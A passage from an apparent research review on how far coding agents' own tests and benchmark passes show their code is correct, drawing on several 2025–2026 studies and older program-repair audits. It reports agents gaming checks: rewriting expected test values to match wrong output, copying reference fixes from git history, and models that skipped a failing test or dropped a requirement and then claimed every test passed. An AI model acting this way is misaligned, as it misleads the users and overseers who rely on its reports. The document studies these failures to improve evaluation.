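In FeatureArc, an agent could change its tests to fit its code, or its code to fit its tests, before the final result. In one experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) prevented this by having four models write test suites from a specification alone. The models wrote eight suites for each request, with one request from each project. Cuadron and Gupta ran every suite against the developers' correct code and, where the same model had ever implemented the request wrongly, against the wrong code too.

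For Fable 5, whose suites accepted wrong code 87.0% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.559/0.870.

| Model | Suites accepting the correct code | Suites rejecting wrong code (95% interval) | Projects with wrong code | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1.0–28.9) | 7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23.3–78.3) | 10 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (42.5–92.7) | 8 | 1.1 |
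| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67.0–97.5) | 20 | 2.6 |

The data are too thin to conclude that a pass on Fable 5's or GPT-5.6's tests is evidence that the code is wrong, although the ratios, taken literally, imply it. The rejection rates come from between 7 and 20 projects. Varying the rejection rate across its interval changes Kimi K3's ratio from 0.6 to 4.9 and GLM-5.2's from 1.3 to 17. The numerator and denominator of each ratio also come from different sets of projects, because the wrong code exists only where the model had failed.

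The ranking of the models is also unreliable, because each model's tests were run against that model's own mistakes. Fable 5 produced wrong code in the fewest projects, and its mistakes may have been subtle and hard for any test to catch. GLM-5.2 failed in the most projects, perhaps with more obvious mistakes, so its ratio of 2.6 doesn't show that it writes better tests.

The first column of figures is more reliable because it does not depend on the few projects with wrong code. Between 44% and 70% of the suites failed to accept correct code. Some may have failed because they called functions by names the developers had not used. The prompt used to produce the specifications included an instruction to list every module path, name and signature that the developers' tests relied on, which was supposed to prevent such mismatches, but a suite could still depend on a convention that the specification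 left open. Between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run. If the table counts those as failing to accept correct code, broken tests explain part of the problem. The table gives no causes, so the share due to mismatched interfaces is unknown.

A larger comparison in the same paper pairs each wrong implementation with a correct one written by the same model for the same request. Ten models reviewed the implementations, about 1,090 pairs each, and could write and run their own tests. The reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in 1.8% of pairs for GLM-5.3-Flash, the lowest rate, and 12.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest. In the rest, the tests gave both versions the same result or passed only the wrong one.

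This comparison avoids the problem of different projects, but its wrong implementations are unusually hard to catch because they came from work an agent had already submitted as complete. Cuadron and Gupta report that agents submit once their own tests pass, so they had probably fixed most of the faults that a model's tests can detect before the comparison began.

### How code and tests come to share a mistake

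In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. They examined all 249 submissions that ran to completion but gave wrong results. Language models classified what had gone wrong with the agent's own checks, and one submission could fall into several categories.

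| Weakness in the agent's checks | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| Relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 175 | 70.3% |
| Shared an assumption or error with the code | 71 | 28.5% |
| Changed the test to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| Used limits too loose to detect an error | 11 | 4.4% |

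A test cannot catch an error that it shares with the code. In one task, Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misread one of the material's parameters and used that reading both in the program and to work out the results its tests should expect. The tests passed because the two calculations agreed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. More tests built on the same reading would have passed too. The agent needed an expected value from another source, such as a published solution.

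In a related task, Kimi K3 first wrote a test with a correct expected value. When its program's output didn't match, it replaced the value with a calculation that gave the same wrong output. In a task about vibration, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the movement being measured, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

The most common weaknesses are less dramatic. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. In the same task, GLM-5.2 checked that the stiffness matrix was symmetric and that moving the whole object caused no strain, but many incorrect solvers also pass those checks.

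These shares describe failures only. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks behind correct submissions, which may have been just as narrow, so we can't tell from the table how much any weakness raises the risk of a wrong result. The classification is also uncertain, because the three judging models agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model decided the rest.

Agents also write tests that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that judges whether any proposed solution to a task is acceptable. Across 19 models, these programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions. In records covering nine of the models, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given.

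In one task, about a bug in Django, the agent wrote a program that rejected valid repairs to `__init__.py`, although the task did not rule them out. Before submitting the program, the agent tried it on a sample repair to `query.py`, the file where the agent expected the change. The program accepted the sample, and the agent never tried a repair to any other file. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. More repairs to `query.py` would not have exposed the problem, and neither would bad repairs, because the program could reject them for the wrong reason.

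Of the 16 faulty programs that Yin and colleagues traced in detail, eight had passed tests of this confirming kind. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its program without ever getting it to accept a complete valid solution. In one banking task, the program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query about past disputes, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's only sample solution left out the same query, and it never passed because the agent had used up its allowance for running the banking system. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

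When an agent tests its own code, the same assumption can cause either a false green or the opposite error, a wrongful rejection. If the agent writes both the code and the test, both follow its assumption and the test passes. The conflict appears only when the test is run on somebody else's correct code, which may partly explain why so many suites in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment rejected the developers' work.

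### What agents gain from testing

Agents still have reason to test their code, because testing can greatly improve it even when a final pass is almost no evidence that it is correct. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs and 40 of the first drafts are correct. Its tests pass on all of those and fail on 40 of the 60 wrong drafts. The agent repairs 35 of the failing drafts properly and alters the other five, or their tests, until they pass. Testing has raised the number of correct programs from 40 to 75. But the 25 wrong programs now pass too, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

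In the finite element study, Hamdi and colleagues compared six models writing code in a single response with the same models working in SimpleAgent, a small system that lets a model run code, test it and revise it. SimpleAgent accepts a submission only if the model's most recent run ended without an error. All 501 submissions met that condition, but only 355 (71%) were correct, so the condition could not help a user tell the correct ones from the rest.

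The models still did better with SimpleAgent than without it. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of correct attempts rose from 32.9% to 65.9%, and on one task it succeeded in all five attempts, up from none. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts rose for all six models. Results improved in 41 of the 102 combinations of model and task and got worse in 12.

Consistency improved less, with the estimated chance that all three attempts succeed rising for four of the six models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the chance of at least one success rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, while the chance of all three succeeding fell from 38.8% to 38.2%. OpenHands, a more elaborate system that also let models run and revise code, improved 31 combinations and worsened 18, partly because many of its runs used up their token budget before submitting anything.

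The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-written tests, because the models in SimpleAgent could also see error messages, explore how the supplied functions behaved and use many more tokens. Some of the benefit may come from noticing that a program crashes. Hamdi and colleagues cite Olausson and others, who found that the gains from models repairing their own code are often modest once the extra computation is counted, and larger when the feedback comes from a stronger model or a human programmer.

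Tests are also supposed to catch regressions, where a new edit breaks something that used to work. In Cuadron and Gupta's main benchmark, agents handled 20 requests in a row on the same project, each in a fresh conversation. According to a language model that classified the failures, regression was the most common first failure in a chain of requests. Of the 1,251 regressions in which an earlier test broke, 1,111 involved hidden tests for one of the agent's own earlier requests. Only 126 broke just the original project's tests, which the agent could run. This difference is what one would expect if agents protect behaviour covered by tests they can run, but it is only suggestive because the projects were small and had few tests of their own.

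A further experiment supports this. When the developers' tests for earlier requests were left in the project, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gain to protection against regressions and to the names and conventions visible in the tests. These tests had an advantage over an agent's own because the developers wrote them independently of the agent's reading of the specification.

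Tests can also appear much more accurate when invalid solutions are easier to recognise. In Yin and colleagues' benchmark, the checking programs GPT-6 Astra wrote accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, so a valid solution was about 12 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. Across the 19 models, this likelihood ratio ranged from about 1.8 to 15. Many of the invalid solutions were unfinished or deliberately spoiled, and no agent had revised them until they passed. Only 47 of the 222 tasks involved changes to code, so the figure can't be applied to a coding agent's own tests, but it does show that models can write checks that help distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones.

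The low ratios come from difficult tasks. The developers' change for a typical stage in FeatureArc added or altered 426 lines of source code. The requests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark were smaller, with a median of 73 changed lines, and agents completed about 95% of them when given one at a time. An agent that says it has finished such a request is usually right, although the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Success also depends on the code the agent starts from. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, and 69.1% when three or more were.

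## Audits of patches that had already passed

Held-out tests catch only the faults that their writers thought to test for. In an audit, researchers re-examine work that has already passed. They run more tests, read the code or read a log of what the agent did. Some of the best-known audits were of repair programs that predate language models. Those programs had no specification to misread and no user to mislead, so their results show what a weak test suite lets through without any attempt to cheat.

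### Repair by deletion

GenProg, RSRepair and AE start with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. They try small edits, run the tests and keep any patch that passes. GenProg reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the patches. The last row of the table covers a program they wrote themselves.

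| Program | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that really passes | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Some of the test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. When Qi and colleagues compared the outputs with the expected ones, 78 of the 133 reported fixes failed on the test suites' own inputs.

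Most of the patches that passed were also wrong, nearly all in the same way. Of 181 passing patches from the three older programs, 163 (90%) had the same effect as a single edit that removes functionality, such as deleting a block of code or inserting an early return. Some removed useful features, and others introduced new security vulnerabilities.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a return statement. Kali found passing patches, and also correct patches, for at least as many defects as any of the three more elaborate programs (see table). Its three correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right repair.

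Patches that delete code often pass a weak test suite. Removing the code responsible for a wrong behaviour will often make the failing test pass, and the tests that already passed will break only if they depend on the deleted code. Most of the 105 defects came with just one failing test, and the deleted code was often lightly tested.

A real repair usually needs new logic, which is harder to find by trial and error. GenProg could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. The edits available to a later repair program included correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches.

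*Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a Java charting library in which a bug made 22 tests fail. A Java version of Kali inserted `if (true) return;` where the code handles a missing state object, so the method returned before doing the rest of its work. All the tests then passed, as they would if they checked only that the method didn't crash. This is similar to edit C in `greeting`, which stops the crash but doesn't give the caller the requested result.

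Better tests stopped GenProg from reporting false successes but did not lead it to any real repairs. Qi and colleagues added a test that exposed each wrong GenProg patch, corrected the scripts and ran GenProg again on those defects. It produced no patches. This is still an improvement for users, because an unfixed bug is easier to notice when a test fails than when a wrong patch passes.

### Judging a patch with tests it was not built on

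In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same effect in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by giving each program two independent test suites. They used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. The course instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements, and a tool generated the other to reach every branch of a model solution. A repair program used one suite to produce a patch, and the researchers tested the patch with the other.

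The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite covered poorly, and they were unlikely to help a program pass a larger share of the held-out tests. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches. The instructor's tests also led to better patches than the generated ones, which suggests that basing tests on what the program is supposed to do matters more than reaching every line.

TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair) was more likely to break something when the original program already passed most of its tests, and the patched version was often worse than the faulty one. A nearly correct program has a lot of working behaviour that a patch can break and little left to fix.

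The students also overfitted to the instructor's tests, even though they could see only how many tests their program passed, not which ones. They could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. Their bug fixes generalised no better than the tools' patches. The students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison shouldn't be extended to professional work.

### Re-testing issues that agents had "solved"

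Language-model agents work from a written description of the problem and usually don't see the tests that will grade their patches. This removes the most direct way of fitting a patch to the tests, but the tests can still be weak.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches that three agent systems produced for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark grades a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

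In one Django patch, the agent changed how session data is encoded, and the existing decoding function could not read the new format. The project already had a test for this, in a file that the benchmark didn't run. An agent that ran the whole test suite when checking its work could have caught the mistake, so this part of the problem is easy to fix.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass on one version of the code and fail on another. They compared each agent's patch with the developers' own and kept only tests whose results were consistent over 20 runs. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%), and on average 83% of those had passed every developer test.

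A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests.

One of the wrong patches closely resembles a silenced warning. The mathematics library SymPy checks that the coordinates of a point are not imaginary. When a user turned automatic evaluation off, the check wrongly rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the condition. The agent made the code skip the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept imaginary coordinates. The benchmark had no test that used an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off.

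Whether the undecided patches are correct mostly depends on details that the issue never mentions. In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file failed because one part of it, the canvas, could not be saved. The agent's patch left the canvas out, so it was still missing after the figure was loaded again, while the developers' patch kept it available. The only request in the issue was for the error to stop, and Wang and colleagues found no specification of which behaviour users should get.

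They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, extrapolating from the patches that were certainly wrong and counting every undecided patch as correct. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true rate could be even higher, because PatchDiff used a small model (GPT-4o mini) and probably missed some differences.

The three agents are also old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The gap between what the tests check and what the developers wanted doesn't depend on the model, but the model does affect how often an agent writes a wrong patch that passes.

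These figures give the share of passing patches that are correct, not how informative a pass is. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the number of correct patches that failed, which an audit of only passing patches cannot provide.

### Passes that agents did not earn

PatchDiff and held-out tests evaluate the final code. The company Scale AI instead audited how agents produced their code. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined the recorded actions behind 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks.

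A pass counts as *unearned* if the run doesn't show the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* if there is also evidence that the agent found a specific way around the evaluation, deliberately used it, and affected the grade or meant to. Without evidence of all three, the pass is still unearned, but a violation is unproven. In one such run, the agent edited a test file, including the expected results, after the user had said the tests needed no changes. The judge recorded a broken instruction, not a violation.

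To sort the runs, a program first searched each log for suspicious actions, such as reading old commits or contacting outside websites. A language model then read the log and gave a verdict, and a second model argued the opposite case. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. Every pass counted as legitimate unless the evidence showed otherwise.

The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, where violations were most common. Each row covers the tasks that Luo and colleagues used to compare models from the same developer.

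| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate (95% interval) | Unearned, no violation proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7) | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76) | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4) | 4 |

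A substantial share of the violations across the benchmarks involved unintended access to a reference solution. The tasks come from real projects whose bugs the developers have since fixed, and in some task environments the project's git history still contained the fix. An agent could find the commit that solved its task and read it. On one task for the automation tool Ansible, GPT-5.6 Sol did this and then submitted code that matched the fix nearly line for line.

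Code copied this way is probably correct, since the developers wrote it, and a user who wanted the bug gone would have received a genuine fix. But the score is wrong, because it is supposed to measure whether the agent can solve the problem itself. The 73% shows how much a verifier can miss when it checks only the result. It doesn't estimate how often Fable 5 silences warnings or games a user's tests, because in ordinary work there is usually no finished fix to copy.

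Removing tasks with violations can also reverse a comparison between models. In the full sample of 70 tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so the newer model looks worse. Without the tasks that had violations, Fable 5 has 13 passes and Fable 5.1 has 32. Fable 5 might have solved some of the other 39 tasks honestly if it hadn't found the answers, but its score is no evidence either way.

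Some of the individual cases are much closer to this report's subject, but they involve older models, and Luo and colleagues present them as illustrations without saying how common they are.

- Claude Opus 4.5 saw a test fail and acknowledged that its own change had caused the failure. It then ran a shorter set of tests that left out the failing one and declared that the tests had passed.
- On another task, Opus 4.5 found that a test failed on its modified code but passed when Python loaded an older, installed copy of the software. It reported that all tests passed.
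- Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give a configuration field the default value "1.0". Doing so broke existing tests, so it removed the default and claimed to have verified every requirement. The benchmark's tests didn't check the stored default, and the work passed.

In each case, the log contains evidence missing from the final result. A reviewer who saw only the last test run would have had no reason to doubt the result.

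### How far to trust the rates

Differences between the models may not fully explain the rise and fall in the table. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not standardise agents' access to the git history or the internet. They decline to attribute the low rates of Fable 5.1 and Astra to better alignment, because a change in access could also have contributed. On SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's ran in SWE-agent, so the two developers' rates are not comparable.

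Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, while the other models in the table had one. A violation in any passing attempt counted against the whole task. The extra attempts would tend to raise Opus 4.7's rate, so they probably make the gap between it and Fable 5 look smaller than it is.

Differences in which tasks the models passed explain only a little of the later drop in the violation rate. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had committed violations on most of the tasks that it passed but Fable 5.1 failed. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the violation rate was still 67% for Fable 5, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1.

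The high rates also occurred on only one benchmark. On the other four, no model in the comparison exceeded 13%. Luo and colleagues cite similar variation found by METR, with OpenAI's o3 reward hacking in 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The rate may have been higher on the first set because the agent could see the scoring function. A coding agent in a self-checking loop can usually see its checks too.

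Two of the authors validated the labels by independently labelling only 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them (87%), but chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. When nearly all cases belong to one category, two people can agree most of the time without being able to tell the categories apart.

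They agreed less often, in 31 of the 39 runs, when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. The same person judged more harshly in every disagreement. The automated verdicts matched all 31 agreed labels, but those are likely the clearest cases. This matters less when an agent printed the developers' fix and copied it than when the verdict depends on what the agent intended.

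### Closing the route an agent used

An audit of logs can at least show where to repair an evaluation. Luo and colleagues tried this on three tasks. For one task, an early repair removed the fix from the git history, and repeating the recorded commands no longer retrieved it. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. Repeating the recorded commands could not have revealed this copy, because they only accessed the git history.

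Another task asked agents to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot. Three AI models had passed by downloading a published description, each from a different place. With the network blocked, each made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. The original passes were very poor evidence that the AI models could do the task reliably.

### Tests that reject correct work

A stricter test suite may require something that was not part of the task. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by hiring 93 developers to remove SWE-bench tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue.

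The filtering missed some flawed tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the filtered set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Models are more likely to fail problems with such tests, so the rate for the whole set must be lower. But even if the remaining 362 problems had no such flaws, about 16% of the set would be affected.

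When tests reject a correct patch, an agent that can't see them only gets a lower score, but an agent that uses them to check its own work may go on to change correct code.

PatchDiff's tests can be wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues judged four of the differing patches correct. For two of them, the test had used an illegal input, for which the program has no defined behaviour. For the other two, the developers' patch included a change unrelated to the issue, which the agent had reasonably not made.

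### When reviewers disagree

All of these audits need a standard of correctness, often the developers' own patch, and that standard can be arbitrary. Qi and colleagues concluded that 36 of the 105 defects in the GenProg studies were places where the developers had later decided the program should behave differently, rather than bugs. A "correct" patch for one of those has to match a decision that nothing in the original code indicates.

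In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), Ye, Martinez and Monperrus checked the accuracy of human verdicts on patches. They collected 638 patches for Java bugs from 14 repair programs that researchers had labelled by hand. They then generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' fixed versions and ran them on the patches. Ten patches that their makers had called correct were wrong, and the errors affected 6 of the 14 programs. The people who judge a patch often built the tool that made it, as with the hand inspection of CodeCureAgent's edits, so it is not surprising that they sometimes accept wrong patches.

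The generated tests caught 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that reviewers had labelled wrong, and wrongly rejected 6 of the 257 labelled correct. An optimisation or imperfection in the developers' patch caused three of those six rejections. On these figures, among patches that had already passed the projects' own suites, correct ones were about 3.5 times as likely as wrong ones to pass the generated tests. Passing is useful extra evidence that a patch is correct, but generating the tests requires a finished fix, which an agent working on a new problem does not have.

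Reviewers can also miss a fault because nobody asks them to look for it. Qi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which programmers answered maintenance questions about GenProg's patches. They answered as accurately as with human-written patches, and with less effort. Nothing in the study indicates that any programmer noticed the GenProg patches were wrong.

Even careful reviewers looking for faults can disagree about the same patch. Three of the programs that Ye and colleagues studied produced an identical patch for a bug in the charting library. One team labelled it correct, another labelled it wrong, and the third couldn't decide. A group of outside experts also called it wrong. Ye and colleagues then discussed the patch by email with two of the teams, who eventually agreed that it was correct.

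## Observations from real repositories

Public repositories show what people and agents do in ordinary projects, where nobody has planted defects or withheld tests. People were silencing warnings long before agents existed, often with good reason, so any figure for agents should be compared with one for people.

### How often people suppress warnings, and why

*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) studies 1,425 open-source Java projects that use the static analyser FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. In 168 projects (12%), a configuration file excluded particular warnings, and in 91 (6%), programmers had put suppression annotations in the code. Twenty projects did both, and about five in six did neither. Most suppressions covered more than one line. The most common scope was a whole class for configuration files (41%) and a whole method for annotations (48%).

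Python programmers seem to do much the same. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted the comments that suppress warnings from Pylint, a Python analyser, in 46 popular projects. They found 7,357, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code. Fourteen projects had none, while Salt had 3,200. More than a third of the comments suppressed warnings about naming and other conventions, and about 10% suppressed warnings about bugs and runtime errors, like the one in the `greeting` example.

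Two researchers on the Java study read the code behind a sample of 368 configuration entries and 340 annotations to find out why people suppress warnings.

| Reason the researchers assigned | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser misidentified the code | 5% | 4% |
| The analyser was right about the pattern, but nothing needed changing | 68% | 61% |
| The problem was real and the programmer left it | 27% | 34% |

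The middle row includes test code, generated files and cases where the analyser's assumptions don't hold. For example, FindBugs warns about a Java class that defines its own `equals` method without a matching `hashCode`. Hash tables need the two to agree, but the omission is harmless if the program never puts the objects in a hash table.

Most suppressions in the first two rows look justified, while those in the last row are silenced warnings. So between a quarter and a third of these human suppressions hid a problem the researchers thought was real, although many of these problems were probably minor, because style and bad practice were among the most frequently suppressed categories. The middle row includes warnings where the suggested change didn't seem worth the effort, and a stricter reader might move some of those to the last row.

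Hu and colleagues relied more on what people said. They read commit messages, wrote to 35 developers (11 replied) and studied reports in which students justified the warnings they had left. False alarms were a common reason in this study, perhaps because people who suppress a warning are more inclined than an outsider to call it false. Another reason was that the developer had misunderstood the warning, so a person can silence a warning about a real fault in good faith.

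### Suppressions that outlive their purpose

In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied in detail, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer hid any warning. A developer might suppress a warning about a class name, rename the class later and forget to remove the comment. The share varied from 3 of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 of 138 in another. Developers tended to remove a suppression within months or leave it for years. Some suppressions from April 2015 were still in place in August 2023.

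A forgotten suppression comment is mostly clutter, but a suppression can also start to hide new warnings. Hu and colleagues followed 1,537 suppressions over time and found that 59 came to cover more warnings than before, at least 184 in all. Whole-file comments accounted for 34 of the 59, but only 6% of the suppressions in the latest versions.

The number of suppressions is a poor measure of how carefully a team works. Developers of one project added 55 in a single commit, which Hu and colleagues cite as an example of a concentrated effort to fix some warnings and suppress the rest. In another project, the total fell from 530 to 230 because the developers deleted 199 files. If an agent had made these changes and were judged by the count alone, the first would look alarming and the second would look like a clean-up.

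### The missing count for agents

No one appears to have published a count of the suppression comments that agents add, compared with those that people add in the same projects. This is the most direct observation the subject lacks, and it looks feasible to make. The largest comparison of Java projects includes more than 18,000 pull requests with agent involvement, and a typical agent pull request in it changes 93 lines. If agents added 1.1 suppressions per 1,000 lines, about one in ten pull requests of that size would contain one.

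The closest substitute is data on TypeScript's `any` type, which tells the compiler to stop checking how the code uses a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent pull requests with 269 human ones, all involving changes to types. On average, agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request, while people added it 0.24 times.

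Agents also used type assertions and non-null assertions more often. A non-null assertion is an exclamation mark that makes the compiler treat a value as not null. In a TypeScript version of `greeting`, writing `findUser(id)!.getName()` would clear the compiler's error, but an unknown id would still crash the function. A search for suppression comments would miss this edit.

The ninefold difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The standardised effect size is small (Cohen's d = 0.32), which implies that a minority of pull requests with many additions pulled up the average. The comparison of means doesn't adjust for size or project, and the agents used more of every type feature that Lee and colleagues examined, good and bad, so some of the gap may reflect larger or more type-heavy changes. The agents also differed from one another, and GitHub's Copilot removed `any` more often than it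 added it. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types, but their data cover only what the agents wrote, not their reasons for writing it.

They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests and rejected 42.6%, but accepted only 25.3% of people's and rejected 2.6%. Projects neither accepted nor rejected the other 72% of people's pull requests. Among those with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' pull requests and 91% of people's, so the agents' higher overall acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers accept such code too easily.

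A proper count would have to separate suppressions an agent had instructions to add from those it added on its own. Pohle's agents and CodeCureAgent both had such instructions, and a raw total would mix their suppression comments with those of an agent that had stopped attempting a repair.

### Tests that check nothing

More is known about the tests in agents' pull requests. Two large studies of their test oracles seem at first to disagree.

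Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They collected the lines added to each test file that a pull request changed, which gave 86,156 patches, and searched them for assertions. Of these patches, 80.2% contained a weak oracle or none.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that bore traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't, across 391 Java projects. Of the test methods added with an agent's involvement, 6.4% had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of the others.

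Most of the difference between 80.2% and 6.4% comes from the studies' definitions. The table applies each study's rules to possible changes to the tests for `greeting`, assuming that each change is the only one in its file.

| Change to the test file | Banik and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New test calls `greeting(7)` and checks nothing | No oracle | No oracle |
| New test checks that the result isn't null | Weak | Has an oracle |
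| New test checks only that `greeting` called `findUser` on a mock (a stand-in object) | Weak | Has an oracle |
| New test expects "Hello Ada" for id 7 | Strong | Has an oracle |
| New test expects an empty string for an unknown id | Strong | Has an oracle |
| New set-up line in an existing test, which keeps its assertion | No oracle | Keeps its oracle |

The last row probably explains much of the 80.2%. If an agent adjusts a test that already has a good assertion, the lines it adds may not contain one. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this and report new files separately. The share of these with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex produced 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes one agent in the first half of 2025. The "weak" label can also be too harsh. A check that `isReserved("admin")` returns true counts as weak because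 it compares no value, but it is a good test for a function that returns only true or false.

The 80.2% supports the claim that the presence of test files is poor evidence of checking. It can't show that agents test worse than people, since the study has no human comparison. Milanese and colleagues' comparison slightly favours the agents, although people more often move checks into helper methods, which this definition ignores. Their sample contains only merged work, which may make agents' tests look slightly better than they are, because Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with the strongest oracles had somewhat better odds of being merged after adjusting for size, agent and other factors (an odds ratio of 1.28).

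Neither study can detect the error in the fifth row's test, which asserts a default that the specification rules out. Both studies record only that an assertion exists, and an assertion that shares the code's mistake passes even though the code is wrong.

### Whether agents weaken existing tests

In the experiments with impossible tasks, agents often edited tests that they couldn't otherwise pass. Milanese and colleagues looked in real projects for the crudest version of this, edits that left a test with no oracle. They found such edits in 458 (0.79%) of the test methods modified with an agent's involvement and in 1,658 (0.49%) of the other modified test methods.

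The agents' rate is higher, but a few projects account for most of the cases. The statistical model estimates that in a typical project, agents remove a test's oracle far less often than people do, while in seven projects they clearly do it more often. Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion either way, which seems right because they didn't inspect the edits, some of which may only have moved the checks into helper methods.

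Their other results show little sign of widespread tampering. In comparable pull requests within the same project, agents deleted and modified tests less often than people did. When agents did modify a test, they were about as likely as people to remove or rewrite an assertion (14.0% versus 13.9%) and more likely to add or rewrite one (23.5% versus 19.6%). Changing an expected "not found" error to an empty string would count in both categories, and the test would still have an oracle. These data therefore limit how often agents could be removing all of a test's checks, but they are little help in estimating how often agents change a test to fit the code.

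Leaving tests alone also has a drawback. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and others in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. An agent that checks its work by running tests has no reason to look at a test that passes.

The choice of projects also affects the comparison. With all the pull requests pooled, agents and people changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). In a typical project, for pull requests of the same size, agents changed it more often than people did (55.0% and 45.8%). Pooling hides this difference because agents contribute more in projects that test less. The `any` comparison doesn't adjust for the choice of projects, so its ninefold gap could be too large or too small.

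### What agents claim in their pull requests

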